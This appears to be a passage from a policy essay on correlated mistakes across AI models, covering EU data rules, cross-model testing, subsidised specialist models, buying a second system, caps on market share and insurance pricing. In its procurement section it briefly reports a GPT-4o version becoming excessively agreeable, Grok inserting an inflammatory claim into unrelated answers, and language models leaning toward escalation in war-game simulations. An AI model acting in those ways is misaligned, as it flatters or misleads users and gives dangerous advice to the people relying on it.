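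The rules could prevent some joint failures by making each developer look for gaps in its training data. For instance, a lender with no records of seasonal workers repaying loans might have to find some. But the requirements apply to each system separately, so three vendors could all comply by training on the same broad dataset, and sharing its cost might be the cheapest way to comply. Their systems would probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes would be more similar across vendors.

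Article 10 also requires developers to consider the place and setting in which people will use the system. This may lead vendors that sell in different countries to collect different data, but it gives vendors that sell in the same country no reason to do so.

### Testing models against one another

Hodel and West propose that governments first require more transparency about models' data, training and objectives, then monitor how similar models are, and finally reward developers for making them different. Hodel and West see monitoring as an early warning of the decline they found in their experiment, which ordinary tests of a model's current performance could miss.

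Testing has a big advantage over disclosure because it requires only the models' answers, not their secret training data. It can reveal shared mistakes whether they come from data, training methods or something else.

Hospital groups could run such tests by trying competing diagnostic products on the same patients, and public leaderboards already collect the results needed for language models. The AI Office has appointed a scientific adviser to support its testing of models, according to Mätzler. But the Act lets the Office evaluate models mainly to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, which it defines narrowly, so it is unclear whether the Office could insist on comparing models' ordinary mistakes. Vendors would struggle to run the tests themselves because they would need their rivals' results.

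The main difficulty is finding enough cases with reliable answers. If two models fail together on 10 of 1,000 cases, their true rate of joint failure could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A regulator that repeated this test every year could easily miss a rise from 1% to 1.5%. Testers could learn more by including extra cases from groups where models often fail. They would also have to keep some cases secret so that developers could not train on them.

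Testers should publish how often models fail on the same cases and each model's own error rate, not just a similarity score. A developer could improve its similarity score by making its model fail on cases that other models get right.

Monitoring reduces correlated failure only if somebody acts on the results. Toups and colleagues found that developers' ordinary improvements rarely fix the cases that every model gets wrong, so whoever does the monitoring could send developers some of these cases. If every developer trained on them, the models might become more alike, but fewer people would be failed by every model.

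### Paying for unusual data

In Hodel and West's final stage, governments could subsidise specialised AI systems that learn from less common data, serve minority communities and produce different outputs from mainstream models. They compare this to policies that preserve variety among banks. The United States has a policy of preserving minority-owned banks and exempts credit unions from federal tax, and the EU's treaty protects banks with different kinds of ownership. These examples show that governments can support variety in an industry, but they don't show that subsidies would keep AI models from failing together.

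Specialised models such as Bielik could fill gaps that larger developers have little reason to fill. Bielik's data covers Polish and EU law and administration, as well as Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two languages with little text online. But Bielik started from a Mistral model, so it may have inherited that model's mistakes.

A government that pays for new data has to decide who may use it. Suppose three vendors' models each miss 90% of cases of a rare tumour, and the government pays for a collection of images that would reduce this to 20% for any model trained on them. The table compares giving the images to one vendor with giving them to all three, assuming that the models' errors are independent if only one vendor has the images and identical if all three do.

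| Who gets the images | Average share of these tumours a model misses | Share missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 67% | 16% |
| All three vendors | 20% | 20% |

Keeping the images exclusive makes the models differ more, but it reduces joint failures only slightly and leaves most patients much worse off. When new data fills a serious gap, a government should usually let everyone use it. Exclusive access makes more sense if the vendors already handle the cases fairly well and most of their remaining errors come from sharing data.

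Specialised models may look worse than they are if governments judge them by general tests. In Hodel and West's experiment, dividing up the data made the models worse at first, but this disadvantage could disappear when each model was tested on text from the community it served. A subsidised model for rural clinics should therefore be tested on rural patients. If it still does worse than a general model on those patients, the clinics should not use it on its own just because it is different.

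### Buying a second system

Governments are large customers and could use their contracts to encourage variety. *AI in Government* (2025), a post by the pseudonymous author prue on the forum LessWrong, proposes that they buy a mix of large general models and smaller specialised ones. Officials would compare the outputs of several models when making critical decisions. The strictest requirements would apply to national security, the courts and essential infrastructure. Cities or states could try the idea first.

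The examples in prue's post support having a second provider more clearly than they support diversifying data. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable, and xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Each problem affected one company's model, so a second provider could have helped. But prue also cites a study of simulated war games in which all five language models tested showed some tendency to escalate conflicts. An agency that consulted all five might have received the same bad advice several times.

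For AI hardware, prue suggests adopting a US Defense Department policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two factories to be able to make each critical electronic component. This helps keep supplies coming if one factory closes, but if both factories make the same design, they will both reproduce any flaw in it. Buying the same base model from two AI vendors has the same weakness.

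Krishnan and colleagues found some evidence of this problem in hiring. Using records from eight American firms, they selected about 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one of them. They fine-tuned eight copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, each on one firm's hiring decisions. The copies were about as accurate as simpler models that shared no foundation model, but only the copies tended to wrongly reject the same people at different firms.

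This suggests that separate fine-tuning data may not be enough if the base model is the same. However, the results are preliminary. Krishnan and colleagues do not report the size of the effect, and they did not test a second foundation model. They also counted a rejection as wrong if the firm had actually called the applicant back, but firms can misjudge applicants too.

LLaMA-2 models without any fine-tuning made errors that were uncorrelated across firms, but they were almost useless at predicting whom firms would call back. A purchasing rule that rewarded only low correlation could favour such models.

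An agency can avoid these problems by testing possible second systems on its own cases. Suppose a public agency uses AI to help decide who qualifies for disability benefits. It collects 2,000 difficult claims, including some from people with rare illnesses and people who have worked in several countries. Experienced staff decide the right answer for each, and the agency makes sure none of the vendors has trained on these claims. The current system gets 300 of them wrong. The agency then tests three possible second systems, each from a different vendor.

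| Possible second system | Claims it gets wrong | Claims both systems get wrong | Claims on which the systems disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model as the current system | 280 | 210 | 160 |
| Different base model | 240 | 190 | 160 |
| Specialist system trained on regional records | 400 | 80 | 540 |

If the agency wants to replace its current system, it should choose the one with a different base model, which makes the fewest mistakes. But if it plans to run two systems and have staff decide whenever the systems disagree, the specialist system may be better. Assuming staff always decide correctly, 80 wrong decisions would remain, compared with 190 for the system with a different base model.

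The specialist system would also give staff 380 more claims to review. They could instead choose the more accurate second system and spend the same time checking random claims on which it agreed with the current one. That would catch only about 39 of the 190 remaining mistakes, so the specialist system is a better use of their time.

The agency should also test both systems on ordinary claims before it decides, because staff could be overwhelmed if the specialist system disagreed with the current one on many easy claims. The agency would have to repeat the tests when a vendor changed its base model, so its contracts should require vendors to announce such changes.

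A rule that only required two vendors would be much cheaper, but it would be easy to satisfy with vendors that sell the same base model under different names or with slightly different fine-tuning. Testing would reveal the shared model even if neither vendor disclosed it. But if staff needed half an hour to settle each of the 2,000 claims, preparing the test would take 1,000 hours. Low-risk uses, such as drafting routine letters, would rarely justify that much work.

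### Limits on concentration

Hodel and West also suggest that regulators could limit the dominance of individual models, but they don't propose a maximum market share or explain how to enforce one. Competition authorities can already block some mergers and act against companies that abuse their market power. The authorities usually consider effects on prices, choice and innovation, not whether products make the same mistakes.

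Kohli's simulation of a market of AI advisers suggests that capping each provider's market share would contain a fault in one provider's model, but not false information that reached every provider.

Breaking up a market could also be expensive. Krishnan and colleagues note that foundation models offer large economies of scale, because many companies can build on them without starting from scratch. If five smaller providers replaced one large one and each trained an equally expensive model, total spending would be about five times as high. If total spending stayed the same, each provider would have only a fifth as much, and their models would probably be worse. The public could then face more mistakes overall, even if fewer of them happened at the same time.

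More providers would also be harder to supervise. A regulator with 60 weeks of expert time could spend 20 weeks on each of three models, but only two weeks on each of thirty. Regulators could focus on the most widely used models, but they would then be more likely to miss a fault in a small provider's model.

A limit on concentration looks better suited to preventing outages and bad updates than to preventing mistakes caused by shared data. Requiring large providers to let customers switch easily might provide some of the same protection at lower cost.

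### Insurance against shared mistakes

Insurers have a financial interest in whether their customers' AI systems fail together. *The AI resilience challenge*, published by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen in November 2026, distinguishes concentration (dependence on the same provider, model or infrastructure) from correlation (similar failures in separate systems, even those from different providers).

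The distinction matters for pricing because an insurer relies on most of its customers not making claims in the same year. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. Claims average $10 million a year, or $10,000 per company. If the errors are independent, claims will exceed $19 million less than once in 200 years.

Now suppose that half of each company's risk comes from a shared flaw, which has a 1% chance each year of causing losses at half of the companies. The average cost is still $10 million, but about once a century the insurer will face claims of around $500 million. To pay them, it would need about $480 million more in capital or reinsurance. If that costs 5% a year, each company's premium has to rise from about $10,000 to $34,000, even though its own chance of a loss has not changed.

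An insurer could instead lower the maximum it pays or refuse to cover shared flaws. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the Zurich report lists higher premiums, lower limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. But Cueto cites Reuters reporting from August that several insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions.

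The report sorts AI risks into four zones:

1. limited, well-understood losses that existing insurance can cover in principle;
2. losses with identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once;
3. errors that are hard to understand, where it may be unclear who is liable;
4. systemic losses whose size and causes are almost impossible to determine in advance.

Better information about training data and joint failures might move some risks from the fourth zone to the second, where an insurer could at least estimate how many customers a flaw would affect.

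The researchers based the report on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and, as Business Quarter notes, did not measure the frequency or cost of systemic AI failures. One of their examples is the 2024 outage in which a faulty cybersecurity update disabled about 8.5 million devices. The outage shows how widely a shared component can spread damage, but neither AI nor shared data caused it.

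In principle, insurers could reward companies for using systems that fail separately. In the example with 1,000 companies, a company that switched to a system without the shared flaw could save the insurer about $25,000 a year in capital costs, even if the new system were just as likely to cause a loss. The insurer could pass much of this saving on as a discount.

But insurers would first need to know which customers' AI systems share a flaw. A report by Lockton Re and Armilla recommends that insurers check how many of their customers depend on the same models, according to Asia Insurance Review. Shared training data is harder to trace, and a discount for using several vendors could reward customers for buying the same underlying system under different labels. According to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker says natural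 disasters have fairly clear geographic limits, while a flaw in a popular AI model can cause losses in many countries and industries at once. Covering buildings far apart, which reduces an insurer's exposure to hurricanes, therefore gives little protection against a shared AI error.

The Zurich report suggests that governments and insurers may have to share the largest losses, as they do in some schemes for natural disasters and terrorism. This could keep insurance available, but if the government's cover were free or very cheap, companies would have less reason to avoid the systems everyone else uses. A government could preserve some of that incentive by charging more to companies whose systems often fail on the same cases as others' do.
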